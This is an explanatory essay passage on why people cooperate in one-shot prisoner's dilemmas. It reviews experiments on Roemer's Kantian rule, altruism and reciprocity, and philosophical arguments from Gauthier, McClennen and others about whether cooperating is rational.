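Altruists, moralists and followers of Roemer's rule can all cooperate in Game A, so we can't learn why people cooperate by counting cooperators. To separate these motives, an experimenter can remove the other player, reveal the other's choice in advance, increase the payoff a player gives up by cooperating, or lower the chance that the choice affects the payoffs. A player who puts a simple rule ahead of his payoffs should ignore most of these changes.

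### Playing against the weather

Some cooperation in laboratory experiments could come from confusion about the payoffs. In *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer’s theory of cooperation*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017) compared choices in a prisoner's dilemma with choices under the same payoffs but without a partner. In the dilemma, each participant chose "circle" (cooperate) or "square" once against an anonymous partner. If both chose circle, each earned €10, and if both chose square, each earned €6. If they chose differently, the one who chose square earned €15 and the other €1. Thirteen of the 46 participants (28 per cent) chose circle.

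Another 20 participants saw the same payoffs, but the temperature in Istanbul replaced the partner's choice. A cool day gave the same payoffs as a partner who chose circle, and a warm day the same payoffs as a partner who chose square. All 20 chose square, and 17 of them explained that square earned more whatever the temperature. If people in both groups had been equally likely to choose circle, all 13 circle choices would have come from the larger group only about 0.5% of the time.

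Confusion can't easily explain the difference, because the two tables are equally easy to read. Something about facing another person made a quarter of the participants give up money, but the comparison doesn't show what it was. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre also asked the cooperators in this and several related games to pick their reasons from a list. They most often chose the higher joint earnings. The second most common reason was "the choice that I'd like everybody to make", which is almost exactly Roemer's question. Few said they liked to help others at a cost to themselves.

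These answers fit Roemer's view that cooperators needn't be altruists. But people gave them after choosing, and in this game the first two reasons support the same action. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre admit that their design doesn't come close to separating Roemer's procedure from preferences for efficiency or fairness. The 28 per cent cooperation rate is also higher than Roemer expects among strangers who have had no chance to build trust.

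Roemer draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's comparisons of human infants with chimpanzees. Tomasello gave pairs a task in which they could get food by working together and then had to share it. The infants cooperated at once and kept doing so, whereas the chimpanzees fought over the food and wouldn't cooperate the next time. This is good evidence that humans readily work together when all of them benefit. It is weaker evidence about Game A, where Bill can get the most by not doing his part while Rose does hers.

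### Six models for one set of choices

A game in which one player moves first gives more information, because the second mover doesn't have to guess what the first mover will do. *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) analysed such a game, which 96 students in Zurich played in 2003. The payoffs were 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection and 5 for cooperating with a defector, and 10 units were worth three Swiss francs. Each student said what they would do as first mover, and how they would reply as second mover to cooperation and to defection. They also estimated how other students would reply. A die roll then determined who moved first in each pair.

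As second movers, 47 per cent of participants always defected, 38 per cent copied the first mover, 9 per cent always cooperated, and 6 per cent did the opposite of the first mover. As first movers, 56 per cent cooperated.

Unconditional altruism can't explain why some students copied the first mover. As in Game B, an altruist must put more weight on the other player's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator (here four fifths) than with a defector (one eighth), so anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator would also cooperate with a defector.

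Homo moralis can explain them, because he universalises a whole plan for both roles. Suppose Bill plans to cooperate as first mover, and imagines meeting someone with the same plan. If they both also reply to cooperation with cooperation, he earns 30 + 30 = 60 across the two roles. If they both defect in reply, he earns 5 + 50 = 55. Replying with cooperation therefore earns him 5 more in the imagined game, while defecting on an actual cooperator gains him 20, so he cooperates if 5k is at least 20(1 − k), which means a weight k of at least four fifths. His reply to a defector doesn't affect the imagined game, because two people with his plan never defect first, so he can defect against an actual defector and earn 10 instead of 5.

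A player who puts Roemer's rule first and his payoff second picks the same plan for the same reasons. So copying the first mover is compatible with a rule that makes no reference to what others do, as long as the rule applies to plans. Thirty-three of the 96 students chose this plan.

Miettinen and colleagues compared six models, using each student's estimates of what others would do. In one, by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, people care more about the other player's payoff when they are ahead than when they are behind. Another added reciprocity to that model. In the following comparison, each model could use different parameters for the four groups of second movers.

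| Model | Share of students it fits | Share it fits minus share of answers it allows | Penalised likelihood score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 40% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Dislike of inequality | 53% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Charness and Rabin | 76% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Charness and Rabin with reciprocity | 76% | 0.26 | 218 |
| Homo moralis | 70% | 0.33 | 289 |

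The second column of numbers corrects for how many answers a model allows, so a model compatible with every possible answer would fit everybody but score zero. The last column comes from a different method, which assumes that people make random errors and penalizes each extra parameter. Homo moralis ranks first by one measure and fourth by the other. If all 96 students must share one set of parameters, the best-fitting weight for both altruism and homo moralis is zero, because about 85 per cent of the students answered defection with defection.

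The comparison has other limits. Each student played only one game, and the models were tested on the same replies that defined the groups, so nobody could check whether a model that fitted those replies would also predict a new choice. Miettinen and colleagues assumed that the students didn't mind risk.

The students' beliefs also make it harder to identify rule followers. On average, they expected 49 per cent to answer cooperation with cooperation, and 47 per cent did. But those who copied the first mover expected 67 per cent to do so, and those who always defected expected 35 per cent. People seem to expect others to act like themselves, which psychologists call the consensus effect. A payoff maximiser with the average copier's beliefs would cooperate as first mover, because cooperating would earn him about 22 and defecting about 15. So when Bill asks "What if we both did this?", he may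 be predicting Rose's behaviour instead of applying a principle.

### Estimating several motives at once

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 participants at Tilburg University each play 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. The participants made choices for both roles and guessed what others would do. Because people can have more than one motive, van Leeuwen and Alger estimated three things for each person: how much they dislike earning less than the other player, how much they dislike earning more, and how much weight they put on the universalised payoff.

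The trust games show how experiments could distinguish rule-following from altruism and dislike of inequality. Suppose Bill can leave himself and Rose with 30 each, or invest. If he invests, Rose can share, which gives each of them R, or keep the money, which gives her 90 and him 10. If Bill is certain that she will keep it, he doesn't expect to receive R. An altruist or somebody who dislikes inequality would then make the same choice whether R is 50 or 70.

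A moralist who would share the money himself does care about R. Suppose his weight on the universalised payoff is one quarter. He expects to lose 20 by investing, which counts as 15 at the remaining weight of three quarters. In the imagined game, investing raises the total over the two roles from 60 to 100 if R is 50, and to 140 if R is 70. A quarter of that gain is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second, so he invests only when R is 70.

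When van Leeuwen and Alger raised R from 50 to 70 in this game, the share of participants who invested rose from 18 to 46 per cent. That doesn't prove that those who invested were moralists, because participants also expected more sharing, 31 per cent instead of 19. The estimates therefore have to use each person's guesses as well as their choices.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated a median weight of 0.10 on the universalised payoff. When they sorted participants into two types, both types had a weight of 0.10. The larger type, with 62 per cent of the sample, disliked being either ahead or behind, and the other disliked only being behind. With three types, the weights were between 0.09 and 0.15. These figures leave out 24 participants whose choices gave extreme estimates.

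A weight of 0.10 is far below the four fifths that homo moralis needed to copy the first mover in Zurich, but that threshold assumes he has no other motive to cooperate. If Bill also dislikes being ahead, a small weight can change his choice. In the Zurich game, someone with no moral weight cooperates with a cooperator if his guilt parameter is at least 0.44. A weight of 0.10 lowers this to 0.39. On its own, a weight of 0.10 wouldn't make Bill hand over his cap in Game A, where homo moralis needs a weight of one half.

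Adding the weight made the models fit the data better, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. But it improved predictions very little when van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's motives from 17 games and used them to predict that person's choice in the 18th.

| What the model includes | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.8% |
| Own payoff only | 48.8% |
| Dislike of being behind or ahead | 55.2% |
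| The same, plus the universalised payoff | 55.5% |
| The same, plus reciprocity instead | 59.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% |

By a strict criterion, the best model included the universalised payoff for 21 of 112 people. For 5 of those 21, the universalised payoff was the only addition to self-interest. The best model included a dislike of being ahead for 77 of the 112.

The estimate also depends on how people treat risk. If each extra euro matters less the more a person has, the weight for the whole sample roughly doubles to 0.20. The models that include it also predict new choices noticeably better when they sort people into one or two types. Many people seem to give some weight to what would happen if everyone did the same, but few seem to act on that alone.

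### Learning what the other player did

If Rose has already made her choice, news of it shouldn't matter to Bill, whether he follows Roemer's rule or maximises his payoff.

In another treatment, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre assured participants that the other player was choosing circle. The share of cooperators rose from 28 to 49 per cent. Many of those who had defected without this assurance mentioned the risk of ending up with €1. About a fifth of people thus seem willing to cooperate but unwilling to go first, which fits the maxim "Cooperate only with cooperators" better than Roemer's rule.

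The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had found almost the opposite in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992). Princeton students played a series of computer games for money, with a different opponent in each, and faced the same prisoner's dilemmas with and without information about the opponent's choice. They cooperated 37 per cent of the time when they didn't know the opponent's choice, 16 per cent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 3 per cent when they knew the opponent had defected.

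The 16 and 3 per cent cooperation rates against known choices can account for at most 19 of the 37 per cent when the choice was unknown. So in at least 18 per cent of cases, a student defected against either known choice but cooperated when the choice was unknown. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect. No payoff maximiser, altruist or homo moralis behaves this way, because each weighs Rose's two possible choices by their probabilities, and if defecting is better against both choices, it is better whatever the probabilities.

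Shafir and Tversky thought that people who don't know the other player's choice fail to think through both possibilities, and that some act as if their own choice could influence the other's. Hofstadter's argument about superrationality would lead to a similar pattern. If Bill and Rose reason alike, Bill's choice is evidence of Rose's, but only until he learns what she chose.

Later experiments also found the effect, but its size varied. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang reported a gap similar to the original in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (2006), while Li and Taplin found a small one in *Examining Whether There Is a Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2002). The table shows their approximate cooperation rates alongside those of the other experiments.

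| Experiment | Other's choice unknown | Other known to cooperate | Other known to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Li and Taplin | 40% | 34% | 17% |
| Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang | 34% | 16% | 9% |
| Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre | 28% | 49% | not tested |
| Miettinen and colleagues | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| van Leeuwen and Alger | 30% | 31% | 6% |

In the last two rows, the first column shows what first movers did. They knew that the other player would see their choice, so some of them may have cooperated to get the other player to cooperate in return. The rows also differ in payoffs and in how many games people played.

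The middle column varies a great deal, and it is not clear from the experiments why. The right-hand column is more consistent. Between 3 and 17 per cent cooperated with a known defector, and some of those may have been altruists or made a mistake. At most a few people seem to follow the simplest version of Roemer's rule, under which Bill hands over his cap to someone who has already kept hers.

### Raising the price of cooperating

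Van Leeuwen and Alger's six dilemmas had different payoffs, so they also test whether people follow a rule regardless of what it costs them. The next table shows how many second movers cooperated after the first mover had cooperated, with the games ordered by how much this cost the second mover. A point was worth 17 euro cents.

| Points the second mover gave up | Points the first mover gained | Second movers who cooperated |
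|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 50% |
| 15 | 65 | 40% |
| 15 | 45 | 29% |
| 25 | 55 | 31% |
| 35 | 45 | 20% |
| 45 | 35 | 15% |

Under Roemer's rule, everybody should cooperate with a cooperator in the first five games. Cooperation fell from 50 to 20 per cent as the number of points a player gave up by cooperating rose from 5 to 35, so at least three in five of those who cooperated at 5 points no longer did so at 35. When cooperating meant giving up 15 points, more people cooperated if the other player gained 65 than if she gained 45. Strict followers of the rule would have cooperated whatever these amounts were, so they can't make up more than a fifth of these participants.

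In the last game, a pair does better if one player cooperates and the other defects, earning 100 points in total against 90 from mutual cooperation. A player can follow Roemer's rule there by defecting first and cooperating with defectors, which costs a second mover 5 points. Ten per cent of participants cooperated with a defector in that game, compared with 13 per cent in another of the six games, where doing so also cost 5 points but the rule gave no reason for it. If participants had universalised their plans, the rate would have been higher in the last game, unless they all chose the other way of following the rule, which is to cooperate first and defect in reply.

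Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, test for duty by lowering the chance that a choice takes effect. Suppose Bill writes his decision on a card and the experimenter opens it with probability π. If she doesn't open it, both players get a fixed outcome. Someone who cares only about consequences should write the same thing whether π is 1 or 0.1, because his decision makes no difference when the card stays closed. This follows from first-order stochastic dominance, the standard assumption that moving probability from a worse result to a better one always improves a gamble.

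If Bill feels a duty to *choose* to cooperate, that duty stays the same however likely the experimenter is to open the card, but his expected loss from cooperating changes. In Game A, he loses 1 by handing over his cap only if the experimenter opens the card, which happens with probability π, so his expected loss is π. With a bonus of 0.3 for doing his duty, he defects when π is 1 and cooperates when π is 0.3 or less. Chen and Schonger point out that the direction of the change indicates where a person's duty lies. If Bill becomes more generous as the card becomes less likely to be opened, he thinks he ought to be more generous than he is.

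The test can't identify everyone who follows a rule. A player who puts cooperation ahead of any payoff cooperates at every π, and so does a full altruist. Homo moralis's choice doesn't vary with π either, if he imagines that Rose's card has the same chance of counting, because π then multiplies both the actual and the universalised gain. A change in behaviour is therefore evidence of a duty that the player weighs against payoffs, but a constant choice doesn't distinguish strict rule followers from altruists.

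Bill may also be generous on the card because he wants to look good, to others or to himself, and this becomes cheaper as π falls. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) shows that such motives can produce behavior that looks exactly like strict duty. Experimenters often look for duty by asking people whether they would do something wrong at each of several prices, then drawing one price at random and carrying out the person's decision at that price. Those who refuse every price seem unwilling to break their principles for money.

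Suppose Bill values a donation at €50 and can give it up for a price between €0 and €200, with every price equally likely. Refusing a single offer of €200 would lose him €150. If he instead refuses every price in the range, one time in four the price is below €50 and he would have refused it anyway. The rest of the time he loses €75 on average, so his expected loss is about €56. If looking principled is worth €60 to him, he will refuse every price in the range, even though he would accept the single offer of €200.

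About 700 participants in the experiment chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation that would treat five tuberculosis patients in India and, on average, save one life. Some faced a single offer of €100, and others faced a list of prices from €0 to €200. Some chose in complete anonymity, while others knew that people would see and judge their decisions.

| | One offer of €100 | A list of prices |
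|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 59% | 48% |
| Observed by others | 63% | 72% |

The figures are the shares of people who preferred the donation to €100. Being watched raised the share by 4 percentage points for a single offer and by 24 points for the list. The differences between the two methods were not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p-values of 6 to 7 per cent). Among another 366 people, who were offered a university voucher instead of the donation, the method made no significant difference.

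The experiment wasn't designed to count people with a strict duty, and the 48 per cent who gave up €100 anonymously may have thought that a life was worth more. But it weakens the easiest argument for strict priority, since a person who refuses every price on a list may gain a good reputation while giving up little. Bénabou and colleagues review the experiments that directly compare consequences with duty, including Chen and Schonger's and van Leeuwen and Alger's, and conclude that the results suggest a mix of the two.

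### Following rules that help nobody

Experimenters can also identify rule followers with a task other than the dilemma. In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), the economists Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov asked participants to walk a figure across a screen with several red traffic lights. The instructions said to wait for green. Waiting cost money, nobody checked, and crossing on red hurt no one. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then grouped people who had waited a long time and had them contribute to a common fund over several rounds. These groups kept up their contributions, while contributions declined in groups of people who had waited less.

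This is the most direct link between following rules in general and cooperating. The common fund was a repeated game, however, so the patient groups may have cooperated partly because they saw that others did. Participants may also have waited at the pointless red light to please the experimenter, and that wish could have carried over to the second task.

Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *Why People Follow Rules* (2025), with more than 14,000 online participants. Between 55 and 70 per cent obeyed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it harmed nobody. Compliance was correlated with beliefs about what others do and approve of.

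These results make it more plausible that people can put a rule ahead of money. They don't show that people choose their rules by universalising. Waiting at the traffic lights costs everyone money and benefits nobody, so someone who applied Roemer's rule would cross on red. Respect for rules and Roemer's reasoning are therefore separate traits, and a cooperator in Game A could have either.

Sydney Levine and colleagues studied the reasoning itself in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020). In their stories, a fisherman considers using a powerful new hook. One person can use it without harming the lake, but if many did, the fish would die out. People judged him more harshly in the version where many others also wanted to use the hook, even though none of them did. The consequences of his act can't explain the difference, because his catch does the same negligible damage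 in both versions.

Ordinary people do seem to ask, at least when they judge someone else's action, what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. But the people judging the stories had nothing at stake, whereas a player in Game A who acts on the answer lowers their own payoff.

### Where the tests agree

The results differ on which model fits best and on whether people cooperate more or less when they learn that the other player has cooperated. They are more consistent in showing that few cooperators are unconditional rule followers or pure altruists. Most people defect against a known defector, and many stop cooperating when they would lose more by cooperating. A pure altruist would be kinder to defectors than to cooperators in the Zurich game, but the students were much kinder to cooperators.

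The most likely remaining candidate is a conditional rule to do one's part in a plan that one would like everybody to follow, as long as others seem to be doing theirs and the sacrifice is moderate. Such a rule is hard to tell apart from reciprocity. In van Leeuwen and Alger's predictions, reciprocity added about four points of accuracy and the universalised payoff almost none, so the evidence for now favours reciprocity as the description of what people do. But the participants were mostly European and American students playing for small sums, and people may keep a rule more strictly when they have chosen it themselves than when an experimenter has just shown them a table.

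## Judging whether it is rational to keep the rule

The people who cooperate in these experiments may be making a mistake. Suppose Bill thinks Rose will hand over her cap in Game A with probability p. He expects 1 + 2p if he hands over his own and 2 + 2p if he keeps it. Keeping it is better by 1 whatever p is, because his choice doesn't cause hers. If both hand over their caps, each gets 3 instead of the 2 they would get if both kept them, but Bill's gain comes entirely from Rose's choice, and handing over his own cap leaves him 1 worse off than keeping it.

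Binmore considers this analysis trivial and finds it more interesting to ask why so many scholars resist it. He counts among them Kant and also Spinoza, who argued that if reason advised one man to save his life by treachery, it would advise all men to do so. Binmore's explanation is that people sometimes have a very good reason to do what everybody else does, such as driving on the left where everyone else does. People used to such cases may apply the same reasoning to the dilemma, where it doesn't work.

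Someone who says that Bill should follow the rule may mean that morality requires it, that he would do well to become a person who follows it, or that he has good reason to follow it in this one swap. Dominance is an objection only to the third claim. But if Kant was right that reason itself requires morality, a moral duty to cooperate would also make cooperating rational. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, considers whether the textbook dilemma would then be impossible, because nobody could be both rational and purely selfish. He answers that no proof that reason requires morality has convinced most philosophers. Their doubt is weak evidence against such a proof, but a Kantian has a more immediate problem in Game A, because on White's reading Kant's theory contains no specific duty to cooperate.

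### Whether like reasoners choose alike

The symmetry argument, on which Hofstadter's superrationality rests, is meant to show that cooperating is rational in this one swap, even for a selfish player. If equally rational players are bound to reach the same answer, Bill has only mutual cooperation and mutual defection to compare. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport made the argument before Hofstadter.

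Bill doesn't need to be certain that Rose will choose as he does. If their choices match with probability m, he expects 3m + (1 − m) = 1 + 2m from cooperating and 2m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 2m from defecting, so cooperating is better if m is above 75 per cent. The threshold is about 71 per cent in Game B and 80 per cent in Game C. Collins also gets 71 per cent for a version with prison sentences of 0, 1, 5 and 10 years.

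This calculation depends on how much more likely Rose is to cooperate if Bill does. In Game A the difference has to be more than 50 percentage points. Two strangers' choices seem unlikely to be so closely linked. If Bill knows that 28 per cent of people in Rose's position cooperate, he learns nothing more about her from his own decision, and p is 0.28 whatever he does. If he doesn't know the figure, his own inclination is some evidence of what other people are like. In the Zurich experiment, students who copied the first mover expected more cooperation than students who always defected, but the gap was only 32 percentage points.

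The link would be strong enough if Rose were an exact copy of Bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this case with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if he predicted that the person would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. In Game A, Bill's own cap, worth 1, corresponds to the thousand dollars, and Rose's cap, worth 2, corresponds to the possible million. Bill giving up his cap is good evidence that Rose will give him hers, but it doesn't cause her to do so.

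Philosophers disagree about which of these facts should guide Bill. Under evidential decision theory, he weighs each outcome by its probability given his own choice, so he gives his cap to a copy of himself. Under causal decision theory, he counts only what his choice can cause, so he keeps it. In experiments, identical and fraternal twins cooperate more often than strangers, but there is no sign that they do so because they reason about symmetry.

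Binmore calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins. Two rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, but it doesn't follow that they can choose which conclusion to reach. If defecting is the rational choice, both will defect. In *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, Sasidevan and Sinha (2015) say he objects that the argument rules out the two outcomes in which the players act differently, and so turns two individual decisions into one collective decision.

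Sasidevan and Sinha answer that the inconsistency lies in the standard theory, which assumes that each player knows the others are as rational as he is, yet lets him consider changing his action alone. In their solution, both players cooperate with the same probability, and each chooses the probability that serves him best. This gives the same results as Roemer's rule, including a probability of 0.75 in Game C. They say that their solution doesn't restrict the outcomes, since two players who randomise can end up in any cell of the table. But neither player can consider a probability that the other doesn't also use, so the solution restricts probabilities instead of actions.

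The standard theory is also consistent. A payoff maximiser can accept that Rose will reason exactly as he does. He expects her to keep her cap, and he keeps his. When he works out what he would get by changing his action alone, he is checking whether a rational player would choose a given action, not predicting that he and Rose will act differently.

Suppose Bill and Rose have both decided to hand over their caps. Collins points out that each can now see a gain from switching. If Bill can take this extra step, so can Rose, and they are back to 2 each. The symmetry argument therefore needs players who reason alike until they reach cooperation and then stop. Two copies of one machine might do that, because neither can depart from its program. Someone still has to show that it is rational for Bill and Rose to stop there.

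### The charge of magical thinking

The social theorist Jon Elster thinks that everyday Kantian reasoning, the kind behind "What if everyone did that?", is a form of magical thinking. In a passage that Istrate quotes in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Elster writes that people believe, or act as if they believed, that they have "a causal influence on outcomes that are effectively outside their control". A voter might think this way if he feels that going to the polls will somehow bring out other people like him.

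Daley and Sadowski (2017) model such players in symmetric two-action games. Their players behave as if choosing an action made the opponent more likely to choose it too. Daley and Sadowski also prove that a set of axioms about behaviour is equivalent to playing this way. In Game A, such a player would cooperate if he acted as though handing over his cap raised Rose's chance of doing the same by more than 50 percentage points.

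Some people do seem to think like this. Shafir and Tversky suspected that this was true of some of their Princeton students, who cooperated less once they knew the other player's choice.

But a person can follow the rule without any false belief. A walker who takes his litter home from an empty beach can know that this won't make anybody else tidy. Roemer's player likewise asks what he would like both players to do, and he needn't think that Rose will do it because he does. This answers Elster, but if Bill admits that his choice has no effect on Rose, he can no longer justify giving up 1 by pointing to the 3 they both get.

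### Choosing what kind of person to be

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify cooperation differently, by asking which disposition, or settled way of choosing, best serves a person's interests. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) sets out the argument for two players. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates if he expects more from cooperating than he would get from mutual defection, and otherwise chooses as a straightforward maximiser would. In Game A, cooperating is worth 1 + 2p to him and mutual defection is worth 2, so he hands over his cap if he thinks Rose is more likely than not to hand over hers, even though he knows that keeping it would be worth 2 + 2p.

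Suppose everyone can see what kind of player everyone else is. A straightforward maximiser gets 2 from everyone he meets, because no constrained maximiser will cooperate with him. A constrained maximiser gets 3 from his own kind and 2 from the rest. If a share r of the population are constrained maximisers, he expects 2 + r, so a player does better as a constrained maximiser. According to MacIntosh (1992), in *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*, Gauthier then adds the principle that an action is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Collins takes Gauthier's argument to rely on repeated interactions and so dismisses it for the one-shot game. But the calculation is for a single meeting, and MacIntosh presents it that way.

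Real people can't see each other's dispositions so clearly, and Gauthier made a second argument for people who can only partly read each other. Let c be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let f be the chance that a constrained maximiser is fooled by a straightforward one, who then gets 4 while he gets 1. In all other cases both players defect and get 2. In Game A their expected payoffs are:

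Constrained maximiser: 2 + rc − (1 − r)f

Straightforward maximiser: 2 + 2rf

A constrained maximiser does better than a straightforward one if c/f is greater than 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers (r = 0.5), the chance that they recognise each other (c) must be more than three times the chance that a defector fools one of them (f). With c at 0.8 and f at 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects 2.3 and a straightforward one 2.2. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, the ratio must be above eleven, so defectors can fool them at most 9 per cent of the time even if constrained maximisers always recognise each other. The ratio must always be above two. If there are no other constrained maximisers, someone who becomes one expects 2 − f and would do better not to.

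Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, doubts that people can read each other well enough. Game theorists call this assumption the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He remarks that any newspaper contains innumerable accounts of successful deceit. People also have a reason to deceive, because if looking trustworthy makes others cooperate, it is most profitable to look trustworthy and defect.

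In an experiment by Orbell and Dawes, people who meant to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma did better when they could decline to play than when they had to play. Under some conditions they also did better than people who meant to defect. Orbell and Dawes concluded that the cooperators were more willing to play because they expected others to be like themselves, not because they could judge anyone's character.

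Perfect recognition wouldn't solve every problem either. Suppose Bill and Rose are both constrained maximisers and both know it. Each will cooperate if they expect the other to, but Mintoff points out that this doesn't determine what they will do, since each may be waiting for the other. We could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular. Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. Bill can then check whether Rose has this trait without first guessing what she will do now.

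The disposition with the highest payoff may also be less attractive than Gauthier's. Peter Danielson wrote computer programs that could read one another before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One, which was close to a constrained maximiser, cooperated with copies of itself and defected against programs that always defected. Another did just as well against those opponents, but it also defected against any program that would cooperate unconditionally. In Game A, it would get 4 against such an opponent, while a constrained maximiser would get only 3. So if Bill chooses his disposition for its payoff, he has a reason to choose one that exploits unconditional followers of Roemer's rule, and no reason to become such a follower.

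Mintoff also objects to how Gauthier sets up the choice. When Bill decides whether to cooperate, he has to allow for Rose deciding too. But when he decides what kind of person to be, Gauthier has him treat r as fixed, although everyone else is making the same decision. Gauthier writes that choosing a disposition is only a device for showing which disposition is best to have. Mintoff doesn't think this helps, because which disposition is best also depends on the dispositions other people have.

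Cooperation sometimes means following a joint plan rather than taking a definite action. In a dilemma that MacIntosh takes from Howard Sobel, the payoffs are 100 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. The best plan is to let a shared coin decide who defects, which gives each player an expected payoff of 50.5. Sobel objects that without a shared coin, neither player can tell from the plan what to do, so even constrained maximisers will defect. MacIntosh replies that they can still choose the best plan available. If each tosses their own coin, each expects 26.5, and if they have no coins at all, they can both cooperate and get 3.

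### Keeping a resolution and changing a preference

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a person could cooperate without acquiring a new disposition. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he described a resolute chooser, who picks the plan that is best as a whole and then carries it out, even if he would prefer something else when the time comes.

David Hume described a case where this would help. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working on the two harvests together, but the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests. Suppose Rose has to hand over her cap today and Bill has to hand over his tomorrow. Tomorrow he will prefer 4 to 3 and keep it. Rose foresees this and keeps hers, so each gets 2. If Bill is resolute and Rose knows it, they both hand over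 their caps and get 3. McClennen argues that a person who always reconsiders does worse by his own standards, so it is odd to call him more rational than the resolute one.

This is a good argument for being resolute when others act on what they expect a person to do later. It is weaker for Bill when he and Rose choose at the same time, since his resolution benefits him only if she knows about it and has made a similar one. A sceptic can also ask why Rose should expect Bill to keep a resolution that he would gain by breaking.

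Duncan MacIntosh argues in *Categorically Rational Preferences and the Structure of Morality* (1998) that people in a prisoner's dilemma can have good instrumental reasons to start preferring mutual cooperation, because the new preference serves their original ones. Bill wants a high payoff for himself. If Rose will cooperate only with someone who sincerely prefers an honest swap, Bill has a selfish reason to acquire that preference. Once he has it, handing over his cap no longer goes against his preferences.

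MacIntosh also thinks a preference can be a reason for action only if people can act on it, what they want is possible, and having the preference makes them more likely to get it. A group's preferences have to meet these conditions jointly, which he calls a kind of universalisability. For example, two people who each want above all to rule the other can't both succeed. He concludes that people whose preferences met the conditions from the start, and who chose rationally after that, would never acquire immoral preferences.

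MacIntosh's proposal has the same weakness as Gauthier's, because it benefits Bill only if Rose can tell that he has changed. If he can convince her without changing, he can keep both caps. Binmore's complaint that the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma also applies, though MacIntosh could accept that, since he aims to explain why rational people would leave the dilemma.

### When a good disposition leads to a bad choice

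Critics have objected more to Gauthier's principle, that an action is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having, than to his arithmetic. In Derek Parfit's best-known counterexample, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to harm a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him irrational for a while. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but the foolish things the man does under its influence are still irrational.

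Holly Smith made a similar criticism of Gauthier in 1991. An intention can be worth forming because of its effect on other people, and this effect doesn't depend on whether the person carries it out. If Rose has handed over her cap because she could see that Bill meant to hand over his, his intention has already had its effect. He still needs a separate reason to hand over his cap and give up 1.

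In 1984, Gauthier applied the principle to nuclear deterrence and accepted an uncomfortable result: if it is rational to be disposed to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate even after the threat has failed. In 1994, he narrowed the principle so that a person has reason to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. Retaliating after a failed threat usually doesn't meet this condition. If Bill has promised Rose his cap and she has already handed over hers, handing his over does meet it, because he gets 3 and would have got 2 if he had never made the promise.

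The narrower principle supports keeping faith with someone who has kept faith. It doesn't support Roemer's rule when Rose defects, because Bill then gets 1, which is less than the 2 he would have had without the rule. It also doesn't refute the dominance objection, because Bill would still get 4 by keeping his cap. Under the principle, he compares his 3 with the 2 he would have had without the rule instead of with that 4. Gauthier and his critics disagree about which comparison to make, and no calculation from the payoffs can settle that.

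The same problem arises for people who aren't selfish, such as Harsanyi's rule utilitarians. Harsanyi preferred rules partly because people can plan their lives better when they can rely on others to follow the rules. But if the rule is always to cooperate, and Bill is certain in Game C that Rose will hand over her cap, he knowingly does less good by handing over his than he could by keeping it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called following a rule in such cases rule worship.

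Harsanyi can answer that a rule utilitarian has committed himself to the rule, just as McClennen's resolute chooser has committed himself to a plan. This answer applies to people who already want the greatest benefit for everyone and know that others have made the same commitment. It shows what such people should require of each other, but it doesn't give a selfish Bill a reason to join them.

### Rules of thumb

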